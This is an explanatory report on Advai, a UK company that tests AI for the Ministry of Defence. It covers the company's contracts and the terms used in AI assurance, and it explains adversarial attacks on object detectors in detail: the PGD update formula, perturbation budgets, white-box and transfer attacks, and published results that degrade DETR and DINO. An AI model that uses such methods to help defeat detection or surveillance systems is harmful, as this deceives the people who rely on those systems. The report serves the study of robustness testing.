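# Advai and robustness testing of AI for British defence customers

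## Advai, its defence customers and the terms used in testing AI

Advai is a London company that looks for the conditions under which artificial intelligence (AI) systems fail. David Sully, its chief executive, and Chris Jefferson, its chief technology officer, founded it in 2020. Its early customers were British defence research bodies, and it now supplies the platform on which the Ministry of Defence compares AI models from rival suppliers. Advai works in AI assurance, which means gathering and judging evidence that an AI system is fit for a stated use, so that people can decide whether to rely on it.

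Most public information about Advai comes from the company or from the government bodies that have paid it, and much of the rest of the record is redacted. Neither source is disinterested, so it matters which of them made a given claim.

### The company

Advai's motto, "We don't make AI - we break it", appears in *Breaking AI to Make it Better*, an April 2025 case study from the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA). DASA funded early-stage defence technology and had been funding Advai since 2020, so the case study partly advertises DASA's own judgement. It says that money from DASA and the ministry's research laboratory helped Advai build "the UK's first dedicated AI assurance capability", but doesn't compare Advai with other firms to support the word "first".

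*A Look at Advai's Assurance Techniques as Listed on CDEI* (Carruthers, 2024), published on the company's website, describes how Advai was founded. Sully, a diplomat working on how governments adopt technology, noticed that people talked about the benefits of AI with little idea of how the systems might go wrong. According to a speaker biography from ISG, Sully was a diplomat for ten years. Jefferson was working on IT systems that manage risk in the financial sector. They began building software together to test and monitor particular functions of individual AI systems. Carruthers writes that the Ministry of Defence was then the only organisation interested in such tests.

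In *TechWatch Live Q&A*, an interview with the British defence contractor QinetiQ, Sully described the method as "chaos-testing". A tester would ordinarily think of a possible fault and then check whether the system has it. Sully claims that Advai's software searches for the weak points itself, so people have less need to guess them first. Much academic research on attacking machine learning also consists of automated search for inputs that break a model.

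Advai is a small company. Companies House's *Company Overview for ADVAI LTD (12540124)*, from the official register of British companies, gives its date of incorporation as 31 March 2020 and its lines of business as IT consultancy, technical testing, and research and development. Companies House's *People for ADVAI LTD (12540124)* lists Sully and Jefferson as directors since that day. Jonathan Luff joined them in October 2022 and resigned in December 2025. Endole's *Advai Ltd*, a commercial summary of the company's filings, lists 21 employees for the year to March 2025, six more than the year before, and net assets of about £746,000. Cash in the bank fell by more than half over the same year, to about £144,000.

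Endole lists four shareholders and names the two founders as the people with significant control. CorpSignals' *Advai Ltd*, a similar summary from May 2026, puts each founder above 25 per cent. It also lists 15 staff, probably the previous year's number, since it matches what Endole's figures imply for March 2024. Endole has no turnover figure, so these summaries don't show how much of Advai's income comes from defence.

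*Advai INSIGHTS*, listed on Digital Marketplace, the government's online catalogue of IT services, offers testing, evaluation and monitoring of AI systems at a list price of £30,000 per licence per month. The service has one interface for technical users, Versus, and another for managers, Insight. The amounts departments actually paid depend on their individual contracts.

### The defence buyers

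The Ministry of Defence (MOD) is behind most of this work, and several of the other organisations mentioned repeatedly are part of it.

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is the ministry's own research body. It employs about 4,800 people, most of them scientists, engineers and analysts, according to Dstl's *From bomb‑proof pants to laser weapons*, and AI is one of more than twenty fields in which it specialises. That makes it an unusually well-informed customer for a testing company. DASA funded other people's ideas. UK Defence Innovation's *A new era for Defence Innovation* records that DASA became part of UK Defence Innovation, a new body with a ring-fenced budget of at least £400 million a year, on 1 July 2025. Dstl and UK Defence Innovation are now both part of the innovation arm of the National Armaments Director Group, according to the Ministry of Defence's *National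 Armaments Director Group*. The ministry created the group in March 2025 to bring together the teams that develop, buy and maintain military equipment.

The Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre (DAIC) describes its role as championing AI across defence, providing common services and expertise, and delivering projects quickly. It belongs to the digital side of the same group. By August 2026 the Ministry of Defence's *NAD Group appoints new Chief Digital and Information Officer* described it as the ministry's centre for AI delivery, working alongside a newer team, Taskforce RAID (the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce). Dstl and DASA paid for research into how AI fails, whereas DAIC wants help choosing between products. The AI Model Arena, which Advai built with DAIC, provides that help.

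The Royal Navy is a prospective user of the technology. It worked on an earlier exercise with Advai and the Accelerated Capability Environment, a Home Office unit that tackles data problems for the public sector. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena*, the exercise was the first time the ministry ran independent side-by-side tests of AI models from several suppliers.

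The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is outside the ministry. It is the part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, that advises government, business and the public on protecting computer systems, so its interest in attacks on AI covers civilian as well as military systems.

DASA, Dstl and DAIC all belong to one department, and a good reputation in one office spreads easily to the next. Praise from DASA, a further project with Dstl and a platform for DAIC are therefore weaker evidence than three independent endorsements would be. Repeat business from Dstl probably counts the most, because Dstl has the staff to judge the technical work.

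### Object detectors and how testers score them

Much of the defence work that has become public concerns object detectors, which are models that locate and label the objects in an image. The input is a grid of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. The output is a list of boxes, each with a position and size, a label such as "van", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Developers train the model on thousands of pictures on which people have drawn the correct boxes, rather than writing rules for what a van looks like. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its boxes come close to the human ones. The operator chooses a confidence threshold, and the system discards any box that scores below it. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more of the vans but also reports more vans that are not there.

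Mean average precision (mAP), the usual score for object detectors, takes account of that trade-off. Testers count a detection as a hit if its label is right and its box overlaps the box drawn by a human by enough, commonly at least half of the total area that the two boxes cover. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are hits, and recall is the share of the real objects that the detector finds.

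Suppose the test pictures contain four vans and the detector draws five boxes with the label "van". In order of falling confidence, they are a hit, a hit, a false alarm, a hit and a false alarm. When the detector has found its first van, its precision is 1. At the second van it is still 1. At the third it is 0.75, because three of the four boxes so far are hits. The detector never finds the fourth van, which contributes 0. The average of these values is

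(1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 ≈ 0.69,

and this is the average precision for vans. The tester repeats the sum for lorries, tanks and every other label, and the mean over all the labels is the mAP. A perfect detector scores 1. Benchmarks differ in the details, and some average over several overlap rules, so two mAP figures are comparable only if the testers computed them in the same way and on the same pictures.

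A single mAP figure leaves out much that matters to a military user. It weights every label equally, so a high score on bicycles can offset a poor one on tanks. It also covers only the pictures in the test set, so if those were all taken on summer days, it doesn't measure performance in snow.

### The van and the tree

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. In the DASA case study, Sully gives the example of a drone whose vision system labels a van as a tree or fails to detect a vehicle at all. An attacker could cause such an error by slightly changing the drone's picture or fixing a printed pattern to the van's roof. A person looking at the picture would still see a van, even if they noticed the pattern.

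The alteration works because the detector calculates its scores from pixel values, and an attacker can search for changes that lower the score for "van" or raise the score for "tree". The resulting pattern may mean nothing to a human eye. Whether the detector labels the van as a tree or misses it entirely depends partly on its list of labels. A model built to find military vehicles may have no label for trees, in which case the concern is that it will draw no box around the van.

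City, University of London (2021), announcing a talk by Advai, described adversarial AI as attacking a neural network (the kind of model behind most modern detectors) through subtle changes to its inputs. Advai's supplier entry, Digital Marketplace's *ADVAI LTD*, describes the manipulation or disruption of AI "using only the inputs to the system". The second definition suits defence better because a pattern on a van's roof does not have to be subtle to work. Both definitions leave out data poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the examples from which a model learns.

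Advai has shown the effect to soldiers. *Advai's Day Out Teaching the Military how to Exploit AI Vulnerabilities* (Carruthers, 2024) describes a general watching live video in which a box follows the general's own face until someone runs a small amount of code and the box disappears. This is a vivid demonstration but weaker evidence of what an enemy could do on the battlefield. The mention of code suggests that the demonstrator altered the digital picture, which an enemy standing in front of a camera normally could not do. A printed pattern needs no access to the video, but it has to keep working as the distance, angle and light change.

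The drone example is also realistic. In September 2026 the Ministry of Defence's *UK4 Notice* invited suppliers to compete on a military object detection task. The models are intended for autonomous drones that operate over land in a swarm.

### Performance, reliability, robustness and security

The ministry lists these four words as separate categories for the AI Model Arena, though sales material for AI tends to use them as if they were degrees of the same quality. *The AI Model Arena*, which Fawcett (2025) wrote for Advai, defines three of them. Reliability is consistent behaviour under normal or expected conditions, robustness is the same under "edge conditions", and security is the same under adversarial ones.

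Fawcett does not define performance, but the other three definitions depend on it, because a model can behave consistently and still do its task badly. For example, a detector could miss every van in sunshine, in fog and under attack. Performance is how well the model does its task on a stated set of ordinary inputs, and the usual measure for an object detector is mAP. The other three terms describe what happens to that performance as conditions vary.

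Imagine a camera that watches the road to a military base, with a detector that has to pick out vans. Its performance is good on the supplier's test pictures, all taken on clear days: it finds 95 vans in every hundred and raises few false alarms. At the gate, on an equally clear day, a van parks in full view and the box around it flickers on and off between frames, though the scene hasn't changed. This is a failure of reliability, which is easy to miss in an average over many pictures. The developers fix the flicker. Then fog comes down and the detector finds only 60 vans in a hundred, so it is reliable but not robust to weather. The developers add foggy pictures to the training data and the figure recovers. On the next clear morning, a driver arrives with a printed sheet on the bonnet and no box appears, which is a failure of security. A rival product trained against printed sheets but not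 on foggy pictures might well detect this vehicle and miss vans in fog.

If fog covers the road on one day in twenty, and traffic is the same every day, the original detector will find an average of about 93 vans in a hundred, down only from 95. A commander may reasonably accept that, or post a sentry on foggy days. The printed sheet's effect can't be averaged in this way, because a driver who knows that it works will use it on every visit, and the vans that carry it are the ones the camera is there to catch. Testers can therefore assess accidental failures by how often a condition occurs and how much harm it does, but for attacks they have to start from what an opponent wants, knows and can change, which security specialists call a threat model.

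Advai does not use "robustness" consistently. Fawcett separates it from security, but Advai's general description of its work defines it more widely, to include adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and changing environments. Researchers often use the wider sense too, which is fine as long as they say which of these they mean. Otherwise, a supplier who has tested a detector only against rain and blur can truthfully call it robust, and a buyer can wrongly conclude that it will withstand enemy attacks. "Security" is also ambiguous. In ordinary computing it also covers protection against theft of data or of the model itself, while Fawcett's definition covers only how the model behaves.

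Advai's defence work raises three questions. What have customers paid Advai to test, and against which conditions or opponents? How do its methods relate to the published research on attacking machine learning? Does testing for military buyers, much of which is not public, contribute anything to AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm?

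## What the published contracts paid for

Only two of Advai's defence contracts have a published price that covers Advai alone. Together they come to £610,849, and both paid for research into new ways of attacking computer vision. Nothing in the published papers suggests that either contract paid for testing a system the armed forces were about to use.

DASA's case study puts nearly all of Advai's work under the heading of AI assurance, a term that covers three quite different kinds of purchase. In attack research, the customer pays for a method of making models fail, which researchers can develop on any typical model. In a model test, the customer pays to find out how well a particular model performs under stated conditions. The result applies only to that model, and perhaps only to that version of it. In advisory work, the customer pays for people's time, for example to write a requirement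 or check a supplier's claims.

In the earlier example of the camera at a military base's gate, attack research might produce a printed sheet that hides a van from a freely available detector. The base commander's camera runs a different detector, so the commander has reason to worry but doesn't know whether it would miss the van. A model test would show whether it would, at least for the sheets and weather the testers tried. An adviser might have told the commander to ask for that test before buying the camera. Attack research still matters to assurance because testers can't try an attack they don't know about, but it isn't evidence that a given product is fit to use.

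### The contracts in date order

DASA describes its first projects with Advai, from 2020, as methods of attack and defence for computer vision and for natural language processing (software that handles text), but gives no prices or contract numbers for them. For the year from April 2022, *Defence and Security Accelerator funded contracts* lists two Advai projects. The government's contracts website has a notice for each, one from September 2022 (Contracts Finder, 2022) and one from March 2023 (Contracts Finder, 2023).

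DASA changed the format of its lists from January 2024, according to the update log in its *Defence and Security Accelerator funding* (2017). The new lists leave out suppliers' names, so they would not identify Advai as the recipient of any later award. For the first quarter of 2024, for example, DASA's *Defence and Security Accelerator funded contracts* (2024) gives a single total of £1,149,000 for one round of its Open Call.

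The sources for the recent work with DAIC are one contract award notice, the Ministry of Defence's *AI Technical & Data Science Support* (2025), and some press coverage, including DSEI Gateway News' *UK to launch AI Model Arena to support suppliers* (2025).

| Date | Customer and work | Price | Kind of purchase | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2020 | DASA: attack and defence methods for vision and text models | No figure found | Attack research, with some work on defences | DASA |
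| 5 September 2022 to 19 September 2023 | Dstl, with DASA funding: a "one shot" attack on computer vision (contract DSTL0000007342, DASA reference ACC2029946) | £296,415 | Attack research | Contracts Finder |
| 24 January to 30 December 2023 | Dstl, with DASA funding: physical adversarial patches (contract DSTL0000012158, DASA reference ACC2029943) | £314,434 | Attack research | Contracts Finder |
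| Nearly complete in April 2025 | Dstl: second phase of the work on patterns | No figure found | Attack research | DASA |
| Before November 2025 | Royal Navy: side-by-side tests of AI models | No figure found | Model tests | DSEI Gateway News |
| Announced November 2025 | DAIC: the AI Model Arena | No figure found | A platform for model tests | DSEI Gateway News |
| 16 December 2025 | DAIC: technical support, data science lot | £17.5 million for five suppliers together; no figure found for Advai's share | Advice | Ministry of Defence |

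The two awards on DASA's list are the same money as the two Dstl contracts, so adding them together would count it twice. DASA lists the awards as its own funding and Dstl issued the purchase orders, but the amounts match to the pound and the reference numbers are the same. Advai signed a further £280,560 contract in September 2025, according to Find a Tender, another government website for contract notices. That contract was probably for the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, rather than for a defence customer.

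### Two contracts to create attacks

The two notices on Contracts Finder describe the work only as "DASA Contract - Published for transparency purposes only", but the attached papers identify the projects. Dstl's *Schedule 2* for the September 2022 contract, a one-page schedule of requirements, gives the contract number, DASA's reference and the project title, "One Shot Adversarial Artificial Intelligence Attack against Computer Vision Systems". Dstl's *Schedule 2* for the January 2023 contract likewise links its contract number to the project on physical adversarial patches, which are printed patterns meant to mislead a camera's software.

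Both titles begin with "Proposal", which suggests that the ideas came from Advai and not from a Dstl specification. The other projects on DASA's list suggest the same. DASA funded 38 projects that year under the heading Rapid Impact, at prices from £45,600 to £399,616, including a collapsible electric jet ski and blood that medics can freeze. Both Advai proposals were in the first round, which closed in April 2022 and had only seven winners, but work on the patches began more than four months after work on the "one shot" attack.

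The September 2022 schedule lists five deliverables from Advai, one of each, but Dstl has redacted what they were, when they were due and what each cost, leaving only the total cost. No acceptance criteria are visible. The purchase order from Dstl (2022) repeats the five lines with the same gaps. The deliverables could be reports, software, printed patterns or a field demonstration. The schedule for the patches contract is no more informative.

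The term "one shot" in the title is also unclear. Machine learning researchers often use it for a method that works from a single example, but it could instead describe an attack that succeeds at the first attempt, without trial queries to the target. Such an attack would be valuable in a war, when there is unlikely to be a chance to test it on the enemy's drones beforehand.

More is public about the terms of the patches contract, because Dstl (2023) published them with the purchase order. The price was firm. Advai had to email a monthly progress report, but Dstl didn't ask for a quality plan. The deliverables had to match the redacted schedule and be of satisfactory quality, in the sense of the Sale of Goods Act 1979. If Dstl didn't reject a deliverable within a reasonable time, it counted as accepted. These are general terms for buying goods and services, and they don't define a successful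 patch. Any such definition would have to be in the redacted schedule. So even if Advai completed the contract without dispute, that wouldn't show that its patches hid anything from a camera.

Under the terms, the ministry also undertook to withhold parts of the contract only "in exceptional circumstances", and to tell the public clearly which categories it had withheld and why. The redacted cells are labelled "Redacted for FOIA purposes", which doesn't specify which of the many exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies. The form on which Advai could have listed commercially sensitive information appears blank in the published copy. This is weak evidence that Dstl had reasons for the redactions besides protecting Advai's trade secrets.

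Security would be an obvious reason, and it raises doubt about whether these contracts were for assurance at all. A pattern that hides a vehicle from a detector has two military uses. Dstl could put it on a British target to test whether British detectors still work, or the army could put it on its own vehicles to hide them from enemy drones. In the same round, DASA paid another company for a laser filter that makes tanks less visible, so it was certainly interested in concealment. DASA's later account emphasises finding weaknesses in AI systems. The titles from 2022 refer to creating attacks and manipulating vision systems, which is compatible with either use, and Dstl may well have wanted both.

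### A Dstl task with its requirements in the open

City, University of London began a related task for Dstl in the same month that Advai began work on the "one shot" attack. Dstl awarded the contract without competition, at a price of £149,717 (Contracts Finder, 2022). This time Dstl published most of what it had asked for, in *Explainability for Vulnerability Identification in AI systems* (2022).

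Explainability methods are meant to show why a model gave a particular answer, for instance by highlighting the pixels that most affected the label "van". Dstl wanted to know whether the same methods could reveal which kinds of input are likely to fool a vision model. Engineers could then write rules to guard against those inputs, whether they were malicious or accidental.

City had to do at least part of the research with physical cameras and a commercially available robot, and to include at least one object detector and one segmentation model (a model that labels every pixel in an image). Dstl also required controls and null hypotheses, so City had to compare its method with a suitable alternative and seriously consider the possibility that it had no effect. About 15 per cent of the work was to be a survey of existing methods and the rest applied research.

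The deliverables were an opening workshop, progress reviews every two months, a final report and the accompanying code. Dstl set no success rate, and the report had to cover approaches that failed as well as those that worked. For the code, Dstl asked only for a proof of concept and said it did not need formal testing. It would accept documents if a member of its technical team could follow the scientific progress from them. It also wanted them written in British English and in language a layman would understand.

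If Dstl usually asks for a workshop, some reviews, a report and rough code from early research, then Advai's five redacted deliverables may have been equally ordinary, and the full schedule might contain no performance target. Omitting one would be defensible, because a customer who insists on a guaranteed success rate will mostly receive proposals for things that already work. But it would also mean that nobody could judge how good the attacks were from the contract papers, even without redactions, and would need to see the results.

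The known terms on publication differ sharply. Dstl wanted to encourage research on AI security in British universities, so it required City to publish all of the research in peer-reviewed, open-access journals and conferences. A tasking form on Contracts Finder, apparently for the same task, lets Dstl publish the material itself if the supplier doesn't. Advai's patches contract has no comparable requirement in its published terms, and it forbids the company to speak to the media about the contract without the ministry's written consent. Dstl evidently doesn't regard every weakness in machine vision as a secret. But City's task was to find weak points so that engineers could protect them, while Advai's was to build working attacks, which an opponent could use more directly.

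### QinetiQ's process for testing cyber-defence agents

Dstl has also paid for work on deciding whether a particular system is ready for use, which was not the purpose of City's task or Advai's two contracts. QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* (2025) describes a test process that the company developed for Dstl during a four-year programme called Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence. The process is for software agents that protect the computer networks of military platforms and can act without waiting for a human operator.

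The process has six phases and runs in cycles. Testers identify the main risks, estimate them, collect evidence to make the estimates less uncertain, and report what they find. The developers can then improve the agent before the next cycle. For example, an agent might disconnect a healthy computer because it mistook normal traffic for an attack. Testers might start with a rough guess at how often this would happen, run the agent on simulated traffic, revise the guess, and decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable on a warship. QinetiQ demonstrated the process on agents that another organisation had trained, so the testers weren't assessing their own agents.

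This is much closer to a model test than to attack research, although Dstl was paying for the method as well as for its use on those agents. A tester following QinetiQ's approach would treat a new attack of the sort Advai develops as one more risk to estimate, alongside accidents, bad data and misuse by the operator. However, QinetiQ is describing its own product, and it explains how the process works without reporting how the agents performed.

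The Royal Navy exercise and the AI Model Arena are the purchases of Advai's work that best match the ordinary idea of assurance. They are also the ones with no known price.

### Advice for the Defence AI Centre

The largest sum connected with Advai, by far, is the £17.5 million in the Ministry of Defence's notice of December 2025. That sum covers five lots. Advai won Data Science, and the others went to Capgemini (AI Data and Technology), Deloitte (AI Assurance), Applied Data Science Partners (Generative AI) and Rowden Technologies (Battlespace Advantage). The ministry received 49 tenders.

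The £17.5 million is the total for all five companies. The notice doesn't break it down by company, and the Ministry of Defence's record of the procurement contains no other notice that might. There is no reason to assume the lots are equal, but an equal split would give Advai £3.5 million, nearly six times the value of its two Dstl contracts combined. The notice also refers to a framework agreement, under which a customer can place orders over time. If that description is right, the total may be a ceiling on spending rather than a sum the ministry has promised to pay.

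The assurance lot went to Deloitte, which is surprising because Advai specialises in assurance, but the notice doesn't show which lots Advai bid for. Because Deloitte won that lot, the £17.5 million can't be accurately cited as money for Advai to test AI. The ministry describes the work as "client-side" technical support for DAIC's programmes, meaning that the suppliers help the customer rather than sell it a product. Advai's lot is therefore best classed as advice, but only provisionally, because the ministry's description of the work breaks off mid-sentence at "and a Data Science". The support might consist of preparing or analysing data, with no testing. If it extends to helping DAIC choose between products, it may create a conflict of interest with Advai's role in the Arena.

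Other parts of the notice look careless too. The field for an earlier notice's number contains "2010/S 123-123456", which is almost certainly a placeholder, and the answer to whether the contractor is a small or medium-sized enterprise is "No", although Advai plainly is one. The notice gives price as the only award criterion. That may be true, but a form completed this way is weak evidence that the ministry ignored quality.

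Advai did not win either of the first two contracts from a newer £180 million programme that makes the government an early customer for British AI companies. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced the winners on 2 December 2026. Arondite received £3.1 million for software that lets the armed forces swap one supplier's AI model for another's without replacing the systems underneath. Doubleword received £2 million to make AI models cheaper for the government to run. Neither contract is for testing, though armed forces that can change models easily will have more use for a reliable way to compare them.

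### The missing results

The contracts show that Dstl was willing to pay Advai about £300,000 at a time to develop attacks on computer vision. They don't show whether the attacks worked, or whether the ministry altered or rejected any system because of what it learned. To judge whether the attacks worked, an outsider would need to know which detectors Advai attacked, how often the attacks succeeded, at what distances and in what light, and whether anyone at Dstl repeated them.

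The best indirect evidence that the first patches were of some use is the second phase, since Dstl probably wouldn't have paid for more work on adversarial patterns otherwise. It may also have funded the second phase because the first left a serious problem unsolved. In DASA's case study, Sully says an advantage of the newer patterns is that they can resemble existing ones and so avoid "visually-jarring patches". The earlier patches were presumably easy for a person to spot, which would limit their use as camouflage even if they fooled every camera.

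Advai's silence about the details isn't evidence either way, because it is restricted from talking to the media. The restriction also makes the public claims about the patches weaker evidence, since outsiders hear only what the ministry has published or agreed to release, and neither the ministry nor Advai has much reason to publicise a failed attack. City had to report its failures to Dstl. If Advai had to do the same, Dstl holds a list of failed attacks, which would be about as useful to other researchers as a list of successful ones.

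Under the terms that Dstl published, Advai must keep its records of the patches contract for six years after the contract ended, until at least December 2029. The terms also allow the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, to ask to see them.

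## Small changes to digital images that defeat object detectors

Dstl's contract papers contain no results, but Advai has published an account of similar work that the NCSC sponsored and oversaw. *Uncovering the Vulnerabilities of Object Detection Models* (Carruthers, 2024) describes how the company attacked five freely available object detectors by altering the image files rather than the scene in front of the camera. According to Carruthers, the changes were too small for a person to see and affected some detectors much more than others.

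### How an attacker finds the change

Researchers usually write a picture's pixel values as one long list, x, and rescale them to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). The attacker looks for a second list, d, to add to it. Developers already have a measure of how wrong a detector's answer is, because they need one for training. This is the loss, L, a single number that is low when the detector's boxes match the correct boxes, y, and high when they don't. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, write the attack as the problem of making that number as large as possible:

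maximise L(x + d, y), where no entry in d is larger than e, up or down.

The altered picture, x + d, is the adversarial example, and e is the attacker's budget. With a budget of 0.01, a pixel value of 0.50 can become any value from 0.49 to 0.51.

A detector's loss usually adds up three kinds of error: wrong labels, badly placed boxes, and mistakes about whether there is an object at all. An attack can therefore relabel a van, hide it, shift its box to one side, or make the detector draw boxes around nothing. An attacker who wants the detector to answer "tree" maximises the loss for the correct answer minus the loss for "tree", L(x + d, y) − L(x + d, tree), which steers the search towards that label.

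There are too many possible changes to try them all, so the attacker uses the gradient. For every number in the picture, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises if that number goes up slightly. Software computes it by working backwards through the model from the loss to the picture. Developers use the same method in training to adjust the model and lower the loss, but the attacker keeps the model fixed and adjusts the picture to raise the loss.

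The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), although in an attack it climbs. The attacker computes the gradient, then moves every pixel value by a small step, a, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative. Any value that has strayed outside the budget goes back to the nearest permitted value, which is the "projection". Then the attacker computes a new gradient and repeats. In symbols,

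xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + a · sign(gₖ)),

where xₖ is the picture after k steps, gₖ is the gradient there and P is the projection. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.500, the budget is 0.01 and the step is 0.004. If the gradient stays positive, the pixel moves to 0.504, then 0.508, then 0.512, which the projection cuts back to 0.510.

It may seem odd that changes of one per cent could matter. They matter because there are so many of them. A picture 640 pixels wide and 640 high, with three colours per pixel, contains 640 × 640 × 3 = 1,228,800 numbers. Imagine a very simple detector that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get its score for "van", and suppose that every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001. The attacker lowers each number that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raises each number that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by only 0.00001, but together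 they lower it by

1,228,800 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 12.3.

If the score started at 3 and the detector draws a box for anything above 0, the box disappears. Random noise of the same size would hardly move the score, because about half of the changes would raise it and half would lower it. The typical net change would be about 0.011, some 1,100 times smaller than the change from an attack. A test with ordinary camera noise is therefore poor evidence of how a detector will cope with an attack.

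The sum above is simpler than a real detector, but it illustrates one explanation for adversarial examples. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that adversarial examples exist because neural networks behave in a largely linear way.

### What the attacker knows and can change

If a detector fails at e = 0.01, a buyer still needs to know who could make such a change, which depends on the threat model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2025) sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In the formula above, the attacker wants a high loss, knows enough about the model to compute its gradient, and can change every pixel by up to e.

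Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems* lists seven classes of attack from an NCSC paper. Small changes to digital images fall within only one of them, manipulating a model's input. Others include poisoning the training data and attacking the hardware.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its internal numbers, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send the model pictures and look at its answers. Many black-box attackers therefore build or download a substitute model, attack that, and hope the altered picture also fools the target. Researchers call this transfer. Grey-box attacks fall in between, for example when the attacker knows the model's design but not its internal numbers.

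Athalye and colleagues complain that researchers use these words inconsistently. They would rather specify whether the attacker knows the model's design, internal numbers, training method and training data, and whether the attacker can send it queries. In their view, a convincing threat model should assume the attacker at least knows the design and training method and can send queries.

White-box access is a realistic assumption for a good deal of military equipment. Anyone can download an open-source detector, so a supplier who adapts one gives attackers a head start. An enemy can also capture a drone, or buy the same model of camera that guards a base's gate. Advai evidently takes the risk seriously. *Assuring Computer Vision in the Security Industry* (Carruthers, 2023) reports that the company's recommendations to a confidential client in the security industry included securing the AI's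 "physical container".

An attacker's level of access can determine how well an attack works. Winter and colleagues, at the French research institute CEA, tried an older attack called TOG on two implementations of the same detector, YOLOv3. TOG cut the mAP of the implementation it came with from 78.7 to 1.9, out of 100, but cut the other's only from 75.8 to 59.5. An attacker who knew that the target was YOLOv3, but not which implementation, could have greatly overestimated the attack's effect.

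### The study for the NCSC

Advai took its test pictures from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. It changed each pixel by 1 per cent of the range from 0 to 255 (e = 0.01), or about two and a half brightness levels. DETR, a detector that uses the transformer design also used in language models, was the most resilient. YOLOv5, a fast detector with an older design, was the least resilient, and Faster R-CNN was in between.

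Carruthers calls the results "striking" but presents the mAP scores only in charts. The post doesn't name the attack algorithm or give the number of steps. Carruthers sensibly warns that results could vary in other situations and that users should test models for their own purposes, which limits how much anyone should rely on the ranking.

Advai's budget of 0.01 was small by academic standards. Athalye and colleagues tested most defences with a budget about three times as large, 0.031 (about 8/255), on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures. But a CIFAR-10 picture has only 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so the changes can add up to at most about 95. In a picture of 640 by 640 pixels, changes of 0.01 can add up to about 12,300. A budget of 0.01 is therefore not feeble for a detector, although it doesn't make Advai's attack 130 times stronger, because a model for large pictures will usually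 give each pixel less weight.

Researchers who attack detectors tend to allow larger changes to the image than Advai did. Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024) used a limit of 10/255, or about 0.039, in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*. Because Advai's limit was smaller, YOLOv5's failure is more notable and DETR's resilience is less so.

A cap on the change to each pixel is also a crude measure of what people notice. Winter and colleagues scored attacks using a measure designed to match human judgement of how different two pictures look. An attack that changed no pixel by more than 7 levels out of 255 scored as more visible than one that changed pixels by up to 10. Carruthers is probably right that changes of 1 per cent, or two and a half levels, are imperceptible, but that figure doesn't prove it.

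### Is DETR really more resilient?

Advai's ranking could reflect a real difference between the detectors or a poor choice of attack, and it is hard to tell which from the literature as a whole. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that there are few comprehensive analyses of attacks on detectors but plenty for image classifiers, which give a whole picture one label. Winter and colleagues found existing attacks almost impossible to compare because researchers had used different pictures, scores and definitions of the budget.

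There is good evidence that DETR is vulnerable to a competent white-box attack. Nazeri and colleagues attacked it on COCO with methods that date from the 2010s. A single step of size 0.03 along the gradient reduced its score from 42.0 to 32.7, a result that a tester might well call resilient. Ten steps of PGD reduced the score to 9.5, and larger steps within the same limit reduced it to 7.0. They concluded that the transformer's attention mechanism, which lets every part of the picture influence every other part, offered no protection.

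*Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) describes AFOG, an attack that learns which areas of a picture are most vulnerable and concentrates its changes there. AFOG cut DETR's score from 42.1 to 4.1 in ten steps with a perturbation budget of 0.031. The paper also lists results for ten earlier attacks on DETR, eight of which left its score above 20, often with a larger budget. Many of these earlier attacks came from work on older kinds of detector, so DETR seemed strong partly because few attacks suited it. If Advai used an attack like these in 2024, its ranking would be unsurprising and now out of date.

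AFOG also reduced YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN to scores between 2 and 3, on a different set of pictures. At that budget, the detectors score too low for a ranking to mean much. The order that Advai found might still hold at a budget of 0.01, which lets the attacker change the image less, but neither Nazeri and colleagues nor Yahn and colleagues tested that budget.

Winter and colleagues also tested an attack that doesn't require access to the target model. They used a method called OSFD to alter pictures using three other detectors, then showed the pictures to DETR and to DINO, a newer transformer detector. DETR lost about 90 per cent of its score each time, while DINO lost between 15 and 40 per cent.

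| Detector | Attacker's access | Attack | Score before | Score after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | White-box | One step, e = 0.03 | 42.0 | 32.7 | Nazeri and colleagues |
| DETR | White-box | PGD, ten steps, limit 0.039 | 42.0 | 7.0 to 9.5 | Nazeri and colleagues |
| DETR | White-box | AFOG, e = 0.031 | 42.1 | 4.1 | Yahn and colleagues |
| DINO | White-box | AFOG, e = 0.031 | 56.8 | 7.3 | Yahn and colleagues |
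| DETR | Black-box | OSFD from three other detectors | 80.3 | 5 to 8 | Winter and colleagues |
| DINO | Black-box | OSFD from three other detectors | 89.6 | 54 to 76 | Winter and colleagues |

The scores before attack differ because Winter and colleagues used easier pictures and a more lenient overlap rule, so only comparisons within a row are reliable. The DINO versions in both rows use the same kind of image-processing front end, Swin-L.

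DINO mostly withstands images that an attacker altered using another model, but it fails badly when the attacker has DINO itself. DETR is also a transformer and did badly against transferred attacks, so being a transformer evidently isn't what protects DINO. DETR may have done badly because it shares its front end, ResNet-50, with Faster R-CNN, one of the models the researchers used to make the altered images. For a military buyer, the ranking of designs probably matters less than whether an enemy has the model or something closely related to it.

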